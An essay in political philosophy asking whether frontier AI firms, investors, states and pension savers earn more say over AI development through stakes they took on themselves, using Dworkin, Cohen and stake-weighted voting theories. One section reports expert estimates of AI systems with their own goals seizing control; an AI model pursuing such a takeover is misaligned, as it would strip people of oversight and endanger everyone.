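# Do Self-Incurred Stakes Earn a Greater Say over AI Development?

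## The claim that having more at stake earns more say over AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, do that work. The harms that researchers worry about, from cyberattacks and engineered diseases to people losing control of AI systems, could reach every country, including the great majority that have no frontier company and no influence over one. So people disagree about who should decide how fast the work goes. The companies and states at the frontier have more money, security and economic growth at stake in AI than others do, and on one view that entitles them to more influence. The difficulty with this view is that they took on much of that stake themselves.

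### Who decides now

The decisions that matter most in this dispute are whether to train a larger model, whether to release it, whether to pause, and what safety rules developers must follow.

In practice, companies decide which AI models to train and release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) distinguishes the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and finds them in different hands with no structure connecting them. Outside evaluators can examine a model and warn about it, but they cannot stop it. Investors could price in the risk but more often reward speed. Governments can regulate within their own borders, but the race to develop AI crosses them.

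In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that work on preventing harm needs time to catch up with what the models can do. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. But a company can pause only its own work. If it stops while its rivals carry on, it could, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, lose years of work and leave the world no safer.

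A general halt would need governments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses a proposed treaty to stop work toward superintelligence as a test case, and gives the decision to the heads of government of the nations that develop frontier AI. If those leaders wrongly carry on, humanity goes extinct. If they wrongly halt, their nations forgo economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits and may fall behind nations that ignored the treaty. Countries with no frontier developer face the same extinction but have no part in the decision. This is troubling because such a treaty probably would come about this way.

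American AI safety rules are largely the companies' own promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) judges that the pact formalises self-regulation as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it and that Congress was at an impasse. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their own external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

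Not everyone who holds this power defends the arrangement. When a television interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). A few months later, in an interview covered by Fortune (2026), he said that a few people had risen to the top of the industry partly by chance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is unimpressed. Amodei wants the race slowed, but his company is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, so Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

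Developers should arguably do most of the safety work because they are the ones who can. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose median rating of general-purpose AI developers' responsibility was 4 or 5 on a five-point scale for nearly all of 24 risks. The survey also found that affected people lacked the agency and leverage to reduce these risks. But a duty to reduce a danger does not give developers the right to decide how much of it other people must bear, just as a factory's responsibility for its smoke does not entitle it to decide how much the town should breathe.

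### "What touches all"

The usual argument for letting more people into a decision starts from a line of Roman law. The Code of Justinian, a sixth-century compilation, contains the rule *quod omnes similiter tangit, ab omnibus comprobetur*, which requires everyone to approve a matter that affects them all similarly. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces it to a passage of private law. The passage required the approval of joint guardians, not of their ward. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) describes how medieval jurists extended the rule, reasoning that its rationale for guardianship might legitimately cover situations that had never come up in Rome. The famous version omits *similiter* ("similarly"), which had limited the rule to cases where everyone stood in much the same position.

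In modern democratic theory the maxim has become the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In an influential 1970 formulation, the American political theorist Robert Dahl wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Fung and Gray (2024) recount in *The All-Affected Principle* that Dahl thought this very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but almost immediately saw awkward consequences. Should people who pay more tax get more voice, since tax decisions affect them more? Should Latin Americans vote in United States elections, as a friend of Dahl's half-seriously proposed? Both questions carry over to AI. Frontier companies could argue, like the high taxpayers, that they should have more say because decisions about AI affect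 them more. Nearly everyone else could argue, like the Latin Americans, that they should have a say because they are affected by decisions in which they have no vote.

Fung and Gray's example is close to the AI case. In a Neal Stephenson novel, a billionaire in Texas starts cooling the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere, which helps some countries and harms others. Even if every American approved, people harmed by the resulting storms would have a complaint, and existing democracies give them no forum for it.

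Theorists disagree about how far the principle reaches. Robert Goodin, another political theorist, would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them, and critics take this as proof that the principle is unworkable. Warren's later chapter, *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), narrows it to effects on people's essential interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives. The more a decision damages those interests, the stronger a person's claim to be included, and a vote is only one form of inclusion. A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people whom a state can coerce through its laws. On that view, a Kenyan has no claim to a say over American AI law, however badly it affects Kenya. Warren objects that this leaves out harms that cross borders, and AI seems a particularly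 good example. It is hard to see why people should get a vote because a government can fine them, but not because a decision might kill them.

### Why unequal stakes seem to justify unequal say

A party's stake in a decision is how much better or worse off it would be under one option than under another. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, suggests measuring it as the largest difference in value for that party between the possible outcomes. A say is recognised power over the decision, such as a vote, a veto or a seat on the board that decides. Being heard or informed is weaker, though Fung and Gray also count speaking at a council meeting or joining a protest march as influence.

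Suppose a town is voting on a new road that would run past ten houses. Three hundred drivers would each save time worth £50, and each of the ten households would lose £20,000 in home value. With one vote per driver and one per household, the road wins by 300 to 10, and the town as a whole is £185,000 worse off. If votes are weighted by stake, the road loses by 200,000 to 15,000. Most people will feel that the households had a grievance under the equal vote. The proportionality principle generalizes this feeling by holding that a party's say in a decision should be proportional to its stake in it. Tännsjö finds this version the natural one for anyone who sees democracy as a way of adding up interests, because it counts how strongly a decision affects people as well as how many it affects.

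Frontier companies and states can use this reasoning in three ways. The argument from investment is that people who have invested vast sums they cannot recover in frontier AI will lose most directly from a bad decision, so they have the strongest claim to decide and the strongest incentive to decide well. The argument from security is that a state whose rivals are building the same technology could lose its independence by falling behind, so it should not have to accept a pace chosen by states that face no such danger. The argument from economic dependence is that a country whose jobs, savings and tax revenue depend on AI would suffer most from a halt, so it should have the most say over whether to halt.

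AI companies do have a lot at stake. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. In his essay, Amodei hints at the security claim when he says that not building the technology may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". But he offers this as a reason to build and does not ask for a greater say because of it.

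Suppose the town also has a haulier who bought a fleet of lorries last month because the road looked likely, and who will lose £300,000 if the council rejects it. The weighted vote now favours the road by 315,000 to 200,000, so it goes past the ten houses because of a purchase their owners had no part in. The reply to all three claims is that nobody gains authority over other people's risks by choosing to risk more themselves.

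### Stakes when the risk is extinction

The road example is a poor guide to AI in one respect, because the road's worst outcome falls on ten households, while some of the people closest to frontier AI think AI's worst outcome could fall on everyone.

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He opened his talk at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (transcribed in *Driverless*, Wells 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in control, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or shortly afterwards. Gibbs (2026),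 in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that he told the audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and said that the companies should immediately stop work on better algorithms.

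Christiano's numbers are for an AI takeover, which is not the same as extinction. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads the stress-testing of alignment (whether models pursue the goals their makers intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%. These are personal judgements, and there is no record of past cases to check them against. But they come from people inside the companies, and advice to stop the work is unlikely to be meant as promotion. Basu reports that Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus.

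If extinction is among the possible outcomes, people's stakes start to look roughly equal, because everyone alive could lose their life. Extinction would kill both an investor with a billion dollars in an AI company and a farmer with none. Tännsjö measures stakes by the largest difference between possible outcomes for a person, and for both of them that is mostly the difference between living and dying. This is close to the case the Roman wording described, where a decision touches all similarly.

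"Roughly" is needed because a twenty-year-old has more years to lose than an eighty-year-old, and someone with an incurable disease may have good reason to want AI sooner. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But none of these differences depends on how much someone has invested or how many data centres their country has.

For one person, a small probability of death counts for less than a certain loss of money, but small risks add up across a population. If a pause would lower the risk of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point, and each life is valued at $1 million, each person's stake in the pause is $100. That valuation is low by the standards of safety regulators in rich countries, yet the total for eight billion people is $800 billion, more than all of Anthropic's estimated computing commitments. This sum leaves out a good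 deal, including the benefits of faster AI, which would also spread widely. But it shows that the risk need not be anywhere near 10% for ordinary people's stakes to outweigh a very large private one. Somebody who thinks the risk is effectively zero can reject this argument, and for them only the uneven stakes in profits, jobs and military strength remain.

The count covers people now living. Tännsjö argues that large political decisions do not affect people several generations ahead in the ordinary sense, because those decisions also determine who will exist. He also argues that failing to bring someone into existence does not affect them at all. If he is right, the loss of all future generations may still be a grave moral wrong, but it does not give anyone else a claim to a say.

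### Protection and control

People with a stake in a decision can claim protection or control. To claim protection is to ask that one's losses be considered, softened or compensated, without asking for power over the decision. To claim control is to ask for a larger share of that power. The householders by the road claim protection if they ask for a noise barrier and compensation for the lost value of their homes, and control if they ask for a veto over the route. In AI, a supplier that asks for a year's notice before a pause is claiming protection, while a developer that asks for a veto within the body that would order the pause is claiming control.

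A large stake does not settle whether a party is owed a say or protection. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined several people who all want to marry someone who loves somebody else. The choice may matter enormously to them, but that gives them no vote on it. Warren agrees, arguing that democracy rests on people's equal moral worth, which the suitors would violate by imposing a life choice on someone else. The suitors might still be owed an honest answer, which would be a modest protection.

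Fung and Gray describe an arrangement of this weaker kind, in which the law requires decision-makers to review how their choices affect people who have no vote. An investor could have both this kind of review and money without making anyone less safe. Compensating an investor for a pause costs the public money, but giving the investor extra votes on whether to pause changes everyone else's chance of survival.

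## When a stake counts as chosen, self-created or imposed

The haulier with the new lorries and the ten householders all stand to lose money over the same road, but they became exposed in different ways. The haulier bought lorries while the council was still deciding. The householders bought homes on a quiet street, and somebody else then proposed the road.

A voluntarily assumed stake, such as shares in an AI company, is one that a party knowingly takes on when it could reasonably have declined. A self-created stake results from the party's own conduct, whether or not the party wanted it. Both are self-incurred stakes. An imposed stake results from other people's choices, and the party could not reasonably avoid it.

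Most voluntarily assumed stakes are also self-created, as when someone buys shares. But a stake can be self-created without being chosen. Suppose a state starts a large AI programme to improve its hospitals and economy. A rival notices the military uses, becomes alarmed, and points some of its missiles at the data centres. The state now has a serious security stake in how fast AI advances. It did not want this stake and may not have foreseen it, but would not have it without the programme. Less often, a stake is chosen but not self-created. Someone who inherits shares in an AI company did nothing to acquire them, but if she keeps them for five years when she could have sold them at any time, she has voluntarily taken on the stake.

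International law also treats the two separately. A state that breaks an obligation can sometimes plead force majeure, that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it impossible to comply. Under the UN International Law Commission's rules, which appear in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a state loses this plea if its own conduct brought the situation about or if it had assumed the risk.

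Some stakes are not chosen, self-created or imposed. A person with an incurable disease, for example, may have a lot to gain from faster AI, but she did not choose that stake and nobody imposed it on her.

### Gambles and meteorites

The best-known attempt to separate chosen risks from unchosen ones comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked in a 1981 article on equality which losses a just society should compensate. He defined option luck as how "deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", where the gambler should have seen the risk coming and could have turned it down. The outcomes of all other risks are brute luck. Knight (2013), in *Luck Egalitarianism*, gives Dworkin's examples of buying shares that rise, which is good option luck, and being hit by an unexpected meteorite, which is bad brute luck.

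Dworkin thought that if people start from a fair division of resources, equality does not require society to help those whose gambles fail, because "the possibility of loss was part of the life they chose". Equality does require help for someone who suddenly goes blind.

He also saw that insurance connects the two kinds of luck. A house fire is brute luck, but an owner who could have bought fire insurance and decided against it has gambled on not having a fire. This matters for AI because nobody can insure against extinction, which would leave no insurer to pay out and nobody to collect. A farmer with no cover against an AI takeover has therefore not taken a gamble, unlike an investor who fails to hedge against a fall in AI shares.

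In *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* (2007), the economist Marc Fleurbaey rejects the idea of option luck. He argues that nobody controls their luck, so we can hold gamblers responsible for gambling but not for losing. This is a serious problem for Dworkin, who was deciding who should bear losses after they occur. It matters less for stakes, because a party has its stake before anyone knows how things will turn out. An investor acquires a stake by placing a bet, and Fleurbaey agrees that people can be responsible for doing so. He also points out that Dworkin accepted that the distinction between option luck and brute luck may be a matter of degree and hard to apply to real cases.

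### Four questions about a stake

Dworkin's definition suggests three questions to ask about any stake, and the idea of a self-created stake adds a fourth.

1. Did the party know about the risk, or should it have known?
2. Did it have a reasonable alternative?
3. What would avoiding the stake have cost?
4. Did the party help cause the danger?

Dworkin's standard for knowledge is what a person should have anticipated, which is stricter than what they actually knew. Someone who buys a house without checking whether the area floods has not knowingly assumed the risk of a flood, but the stake is still self-created because it results from the purchase. Ignorance can therefore keep a stake from being voluntarily assumed without making it imposed.

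In *Liberty, Desert, and the Market* (2004), the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice is non-voluntary if and only if a person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, with acceptability judged by an objective standard. The person's reason for choosing therefore matters as well as her options. A worker who uses her employer's AI system because she would otherwise lose her home does not do so voluntarily, but a colleague in the same position who likes the system and would use it anyway does.

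Nozick tied freedom to rights, so that a person is unfree only when others stop him doing what he has a right to do. In *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, the libertarian economist Anthony de Jasay makes a related complaint about Olsaretti's account, that it allows people to be forced without anybody forcing them. The question here is whether the party could reasonably have stayed out, and the answer is the same whether a bully or a bad harvest removed the alternatives. De Jasay's objection would be a good one if the aim were to find somebody to blame.

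Whether an alternative is reasonable depends largely on how much a person would lose by taking it, which can range from almost nothing to financial ruin. Someone who passes up AI shares loses a possible profit, while someone who passes up a job may be unable to pay the rent. There is no exact loss at which a choice stops being voluntary, which is the main reason the distinction comes in degrees.

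A self-created stake can involve exposing oneself to a danger, causing the danger, or both. A family that moves to a flood plain exposes itself to floods. A landowner who drains the marsh upstream makes the floods worse for everyone below, perhaps including himself. Many people with a stake in AI are like the family, and frontier developers are more like the landowner. Causing a danger is also a matter of degree. The 2001 articles bar a state from pleading force majeure if the situation is "due" to its conduct, but they bar it from pleading necessity, the claim that it had to break a rule to protect an essential interest, if it merely "contributed" to the situation.

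### Investors, firms, towns and states

An early investor in an AI company is the clearest case of a chosen stake. Someone who put $1 million into a frontier developer in 2021 knew that young companies often fail, and he could have bought something else, giving up a profit he might never have made. His money also helped pay for training the models, so he contributed a little to the danger. He may not have been able to know in 2021 how dangerous the technology would become, but it was obvious that he could lose his money, which is the stake he would cite if he opposed a pause. People who buy shares when Anthropic lists will have less excuse for not knowing the danger, since the company has warned investors of catastrophic risks.

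A firm that can no longer work without an AI model is harder to classify, because it may have had an alternative when it adopted the model even if it has none now. Suppose an accountancy firm replaces its junior staff with a model, and three years later nobody there can do the work by hand. The firm had an alternative when it switched, so its stake is still self-incurred. Now suppose a second firm held out until its rivals had switched and halved their prices, and then switched to avoid closing. The second firm now depends on the model as much as the first, but its choice was non-voluntary on Olsaretti's definition, because the early adopters had taken away its alternative.

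Suppose a town lost its paper mill and then accepted a data centre, which soon paid 40% of its local taxes. The council knew what it was signing and could have refused, but refusing might have meant closing a school. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson raised a similar problem for Dworkin's followers, objecting that they would have to treat someone who gives up a wage to look after children or sick relatives, usually a woman, as having chosen to be poor. Knight recounts the reply that such carers never had the same options as other people, so their low income is not simply their choice. The same can be said of the town. A rich suburb that took the same data centre to cut its taxes would have a much weaker case for calling its dependence unchosen.

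A country may start building frontier AI only because others have, even though it knows the risks and could stay out. Whether staying out was a reasonable alternative depends on how likely its rivals were to win and what they would then do, and its government may be wrong about both. Olsaretti's *The Concept of Voluntariness* accepts that a chooser's beliefs can affect whether a choice is voluntary, and asks whether only some beliefs should count. It seems that only well-supported ones should. Otherwise, a government's programme could count as involuntary merely because the government was frightened enough. Even if the fear is well founded, joining gives the other countries one more competitor to worry about.

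Taiwan has all three kinds of stake. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. The government helped to found the largest chip maker, TSMC, in 1987 and has supported the industry since, so the island's economic stake in AI is largely chosen. The factories may also have made Taiwan more of a target in any conflict over AI. If so, that part of its security stake is self-created, because Taiwan built the factories but did not want the added danger. Some people argue instead that the factories protect Taiwan because an invader would not want to destroy them. China's claim to the island is older than the chip industry, so the danger from that claim is imposed.

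The question of whether Taiwan's stake is self-incurred has no single answer. A pause in AI development would cut chip orders and might make the island a less valuable target, but it would not change China's claim to it. One would have to judge each of these effects separately, and nobody can say precisely how much of the danger of invasion is due to the chips.

### Savers who never chose AI

Many people with money in AI companies never decided to put it there. In the United States, teachers, police officers and civil servants get their pensions from state and local funds. The Equable Institute, a nonprofit that studies these funds, estimates in *State of Pensions 2026* that 8–10% of their assets are in AI companies. It considers this an undercount, because funds reveal little about their private equity or about shares that outside managers hold for them. John (2026), in *'There is no escaping'*,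 reports that by November the institute's estimate was $578–707 billion, or 9–11% of the funds' assets. The largest single holding was $47.3 billion in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI.

People who save through index funds, which hold every share in a market index in proportion to its value, are probably even more exposed. In *如何回避AI？* ("How to avoid AI?"), Zhao Ying reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies building AI infrastructure make up about 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index therefore has about $40,000 in those companies without having picked any of them. Their stake in AI itself is smaller, because the group includes large cloud computing companies that also earn a great deal from other businesses. Investing abroad only partly avoids this exposure, because three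 chip makers account for more than a quarter of the main emerging-markets index.

Nvidia's share price fell by 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026, and it ended November about 36% below its peak. The average public pension fund has about 2.5% of its assets in Nvidia, so a 36% fall costs it roughly 0.9% of its total assets, which is unpleasant but bearable. If all their AI holdings halved in value, public pension funds would lose about $290–350 billion.

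Most of these savers did not know they were exposed to AI. Anthony Randazzo, who runs the Equable Institute, told John that many pension fund trustees do not know their funds' full exposure. In *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions*, Randazzo describes how staff at Los Angeles County's $94 billion fund reviewed its holdings and found that between 8% and 19% were tied to AI, a concentration nobody had intended. If the professionals had to investigate to learn this, a school caretaker could hardly be expected to know it.

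Most savers also had no good alternative. A teacher usually cannot move her pension elsewhere. A saver with a 401(k), the American workplace account in which the saver bears the losses, can usually switch funds, but leaving the plan often means giving up the employer's contributions. Every option also carries some risk, since even cash loses value to inflation. A fair test would compare what savers hold with the most cautious option they could reasonably have taken, and count only the extra risk as chosen. By that test, a saver who moved everything into a technology fund chose nearly all of their AI exposure, one who never left the default fund chose much less of it, and the teacher chose almost none.

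No single saver does much to cause the danger, but together savers may make it harder to reduce. Lee (2026) argues in *Your 401(k) Is Propping Up the AI Bubble* that Americans' retirement savings are so heavily tied to about a dozen technology companies that any regulation that might lower the companies' value becomes politically difficult. If Lee is right, savers who never chose to back these companies are helping to shield them from regulation.

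### When somebody else makes the choice

Pension boards, unlike savers, can reduce their exposure. California's CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the country, cut its Nvidia holding from about 76 million shares to 46 million in the first half of 2026. The autumn fall would have reduced the value of the smaller holding by about $5 billion and the larger one by nearly $9 billion. Zhao reports that the chief investment officer of New York City's retirement system turned down a private equity fund because it held too much AI. Other large schemes have reduced their American shares for the same reason, according to a report that Tapper (2026) reposted in *Pensions cut US equities over AI concentration risk*.

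Most boards seem to have accepted the market's level of exposure to AI. Zhao cites an analysis by Markov Processes International of about 50 large pension funds, which found that their average excess exposure to AI was close to zero. CalPERS was an exception, as its excess had been growing even as it sold Nvidia shares, mainly because of its investments in large private companies. A board that goes beyond the market like this has voluntarily assumed a stake, and one that never checks its exposure has at least created one.

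The losses, however, fall on other people. Randazzo told John that when AI shares fall, taxpayers and public services such as schools bear the cost first, because governments must make up the shortfall in the pension funds. Public employees may pay later, through smaller benefits, but they have some influence over the funds. In *Labor's Capital*, Anzia and Spindel (2025) describe how public-sector unions represent members in politics and serve on the boards that govern the funds. A parent whose child's school loses a teacher can influence the funds only by voting in state and local elections, and the child can't vote.

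Whether a representative's choice counts as a person's own seems to depend on whether that person authorised it, could have influenced it, and could reasonably have left. Shareholders largely meet all three conditions, since they bought in knowing that the directors would decide, and can usually sell. Employees of an AI company agreed to work there, and many could find other jobs, but few have any influence over how much the company borrows. Citizens each have one vote among millions, some voted against the government that built the data centres, and emigrating is expensive.

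It is better to judge the stakes of a government and its citizens separately. When a government borrows heavily to build data centres, its own stake is self-incurred, while its citizens' stakes are mostly imposed, partly by the government itself. Holding citizens to everything their government does would mean that a baby born in 2026 had chosen her country's dependence on AI. But if the government were treated as equally innocent, it could point to the jobs and pensions now at risk as a stake that nobody chose. A finance minister who says that a halt would hurt pensioners may be right about them, but the ministry's own stake is still self-incurred.

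How far a group's choice counts as its members' own also depends on how it was made. If the town that lost its mill voted 70 to 30 for the data centre in a referendum, the 70% came close to choosing the stake themselves. The 30% also have some share in the decision, though a smaller one, because they took part in a fair vote. If the council signed the deal in private and announced it afterwards, hardly any residents chose the stake.

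## How theories of stake-weighted say treat self-incurred stakes

Even if the council knows exactly how much of the haulier's £300,000 he chose to put at risk, it still has to decide whether that part should count for less when it weighs votes. Theorists who defend stake-weighted voting mostly do not ask this directly, but what they say about rich investors, landowners and workers who sign contracts helps answer it.

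### Power in proportion to stakes

The philosopher Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, the economist who rejects option luck, defend the proportionality principle in detail in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). They think that power in proportion to stakes describes existing democracies better than equal power does. If every citizen had equal power over every decision, the whole country would vote on one town's parking rules. In practice the town decides, because its residents have the most at stake. Equal votes in a national election are then a special case of proportionality, since citizens' stakes in national politics are roughly equal.

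The principle also determines who gets a vote, since it gives some power to everyone with a stake and none to anyone else. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that this points towards some kind of world government, because many decisions now have worldwide effects.

On their account, a person's stake is how differently that person's interests would fare under the options, with interests understood as human flourishing. It is not a strength of feeling or a sum of money. An investor's loss therefore counts only as far as it makes the investor's life go worse. Losing $1 million would ruin most people but might barely affect a billionaire's life.

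Part of their argument is that equal votes are disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because such votes subject the people with the most to lose to the will of people with little or no reason to care. They also prove a result about voting.

### Why the weighted vote picks the best option

Take two options, x and y, such as pausing AI development and carrying on. Write Iᵢ(x) for how well person i's interests fare under x, and Iᵢ(y) for how well they fare under y. Then apply a function f to both numbers. The function is concave, which means that each extra unit of well-being adds less to f than the one before, so a given gain counts for more when it goes to somebody who is badly off. Person i's voting weight is the size of the difference:

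|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so the weight is the same whichever option the person prefers. Everyone votes for the option that is better for them, and the option with more weight behind it wins. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that this vote always ranks the options by the sum of f(Iᵢ) across everyone, so it picks the option that does most for people's well-being, counting gains to the worst off for more.

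Suppose f is the square root. Anna and Ben each have a well-being of 100 under x and 81 under y, while Cora, who is much worse off, has 4 under x and 25 under y. The square roots for Anna and Ben are 10 and 9, so each has a weight of 1 and votes for x. Cora's are 2 and 5, so she has a weight of 3 and votes for y. The weighted vote is three to two for y, though x would win by two to one if the votes were equal.

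The square roots add up to 10 + 10 + 2 = 22 under option x and 9 + 9 + 5 = 23 under option y, so y is ahead by 1, which is also its margin in the vote. The two margins must match because the weight behind y is what its supporters would gain from it, the weight behind x is what everyone else would lose from y, and the gains minus the losses equal the difference between the totals.

Without the concave function, Cora's weight would be 21 against a combined 38 for Anna and Ben, and x would win.

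The result also rules out a problem with majority voting, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The weighted vote gives each option a single total, so the ranking cannot be circular.

One might object that anybody who could measure stakes this precisely would already know the best option and not need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that we often know roughly how much people have at stake without knowing which side they are on. This reply works well for a decision about a road but poorly for AI, because who has most at stake depends on how likely one thinks extinction is. People would have to settle much of their disagreement about AI before they could agree on the weights.

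### What the formula leaves open

The weight of a person's say depends on how differently the options would affect their interests, whatever caused the difference. If a haulier's life would get worse by as much as a householder's, he gets the same weight for his lorries as she gets for her house.

But Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that the measure of interests has to come from a theory of justice, since otherwise proportional power would sometimes work against justice. A theory on which people should bear the consequences of their own gambles would count the haulier's stake for less, while one concerned only with how well people's lives go would count it in full. Their principle therefore does not determine how to count self-incurred stakes until somebody pairs it with a theory of justice that does. They favour a liberal egalitarian theory, in which everybody is master of their own life,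 but theories of that kind disagree about how far people should bear the consequences of their choices.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey cite shareholder votes in proportion to shares as a common application of their principle, which suggests that a bought stake can earn power, at least over the thing bought. But they are suspicious when people defend unequal power in firms, families and religious groups on the ground that members joined voluntarily, because leaving a job is expensive and poverty pushes people into bad ones.

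The second remark means that people don't lose their say because they made a choice, not that chosen stakes earn nothing. On their view, a worker who accepted a job knowing that the boss made all the decisions still has a claim to a voice, and the same would presumably go for a firm's staff who agreed to rely on an AI model. The remark gives less support to an AI investor, because the examples are of people who had poor options to begin with, and the investor could have bought government bonds. Keeping an ordinary say after making a choice is also different from gaining a larger one by making it.

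### Autonomy and the rich investor

The political theorists Kim Angell and Robert Huseby defend a version of the principle based on autonomy, the idea that people should direct their own lives. Where people can only decide something together, they should at least share control over the decision. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (2020) concludes that a person's weight in a decision should equal her share of its total effect on everyone's interests, worked out separately for each decision.

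In their example, three people vote on three questions. Each question matters immensely to a different person, and the other two mildly oppose what she wants. With equal votes, each person loses on the question she cares about most, whereas weighted votes let her win it and so give her more control over her own life.

Angell and Huseby object that Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give more weight to a poor person whom the decision barely affects than to a better-off person whose life plans depend on it. This does not fit Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula, which gives zero weight to anyone whose interests are the same under both options, however poor they are. It is harder to answer Angell and Huseby's objection that people disagree about what justice requires, and that building one theory of justice into the weights settles that disagreement before anybody has voted.

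Whether to discount chosen stakes is this kind of disagreement. Governments at the frontier of AI would probably say that their rivals forced them to develop it, while other governments would say that the frontier governments chose to. If the weights depend on who is right, the members of an international body would have to agree on the answer before they could vote on it. Angell and Huseby still face some of this problem, because they would exclude some interests, such as an interest in harming others, and would give more weight to the autonomy of people who have little of it.

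They see that their view might let the rich buy influence, since investments and property are interests too. They reply that if a rich person stands to gain from a planned factory, other people, perhaps many more of them, may have an interest in wildlife, open space or affordable housing. They add that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, and that money is a poor guide to the strength of an interest, so a billionaire's large loss may weigh less than a poor community's loss of a place its way of life depends on. They concede that some rich people, having more interests, will still have more say than some poor people.

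These replies concern the size of the investor's stake, so they work equally well against someone who inherited a fortune and someone who borrowed one to bet on AI. They may be enough to answer the ordinary billionaire.

Angell and Huseby measure how much a decision affects someone partly by how far her life plans depend on it. The plans of a founder who has spent twenty years building an AI company depend almost entirely on decisions about AI development. She chose those plans, and autonomy is valuable largely because people can make such choices. So a theory based on autonomy may give more weight to self-incurred stakes than one based on welfare, which its defenders might not welcome.

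### Equal voting power and expensive tastes

Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, find no good excuse for letting dual citizens vote in two countries when nobody may vote twice in the same election. They think everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. They still think a person with property in both Australia and the United States should vote in both, but with fractions of a vote that add up to one. In a passage that Angell and Huseby quote, Goodin and Tanasoca write that giving more votes to people with more material interests would "fly in the face of the equalizing impulse" of democracy.

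Britain once let people with enough money gain a second vote by buying a stake in another constituency, a practice these theories reject. Goodin notes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that until the early twentieth century a person with estates in two constituencies could vote in both, and that in 1911 more than 6% of people on the electoral register were plural voters of this kind.

If everyone got the same number of votes, buying AI shares would bring no extra ones, though it might change how people used theirs. Suppose everyone has 100 voting points a year. An investor who cares about little else might use 90 of them on AI, while a farmer who also has to protect her water, her land and her children's school uses 20. The investor then has four and a half times her influence over AI, but only 10 points left for everything else. No one could use more than 100 points a year on AI, however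 much they had invested.

Goodin and Tanasoca compare having more interests than other people to having expensive tastes, an idea from a debate about equality. In *What is Equality?* (1981), Dworkin argued against the view that a just society gives everybody equal welfare, meaning roughly that they are equally satisfied. One of his examples is Louis, who needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to be as satisfied as other people are with ordinary food. If justice required equal welfare, everybody else would have to pay for the claret. Most people feel that Louis should pay for it himself, and Goodin and Tanasoca would say something similar to a person who needs extra votes to protect unusually many interests.

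The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed with Dworkin that Louis should not be compensated. Dworkin's reason was that a just society owes people fair shares of resources and need not make up for what their tastes cost. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), Cohen instead refuses Louis because he deliberately schooled himself into the taste. Cohen contrasts him with Paul, who loves photography but cannot afford it. Paul could afford fishing, but he cannot help hating it, so his life is much less pleasant than that of Fred, who happens to love fishing. Dworkin would give Paul nothing, whereas Cohen would subsidise his photography, because he draws the line "between responsibility and bad luck, not between preferences and resources".

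If extra votes are like extra money, the AI investor is in Louis's position and the teacher whose pension fund holds Nvidia shares is closer to Paul's. On Dworkin's reasoning, neither would get extra votes. On Cohen's, the investor would get none, but the teacher would have some kind of claim, though not necessarily to votes. Cohen says that someone who could not have avoided a disadvantage but could now overcome it may ask for help in doing so. For the teacher, that help might be the right to move her pension.

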